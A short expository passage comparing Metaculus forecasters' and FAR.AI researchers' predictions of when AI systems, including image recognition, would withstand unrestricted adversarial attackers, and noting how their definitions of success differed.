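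Metaculus forecasters and FAR.AI's researchers disagreed about the pace of progress, although they defined success differently. The Metaculus forecasters gave about a 75% chance that image recognition would withstand unrestricted attackers by July 2029. FAR.AI's researchers, whose definition allowed harmless errors but covered every kind of AI system, thought success unlikely before 2033 if transformative AI was close. Progress so far has been closer to FAR.AI's forecast.
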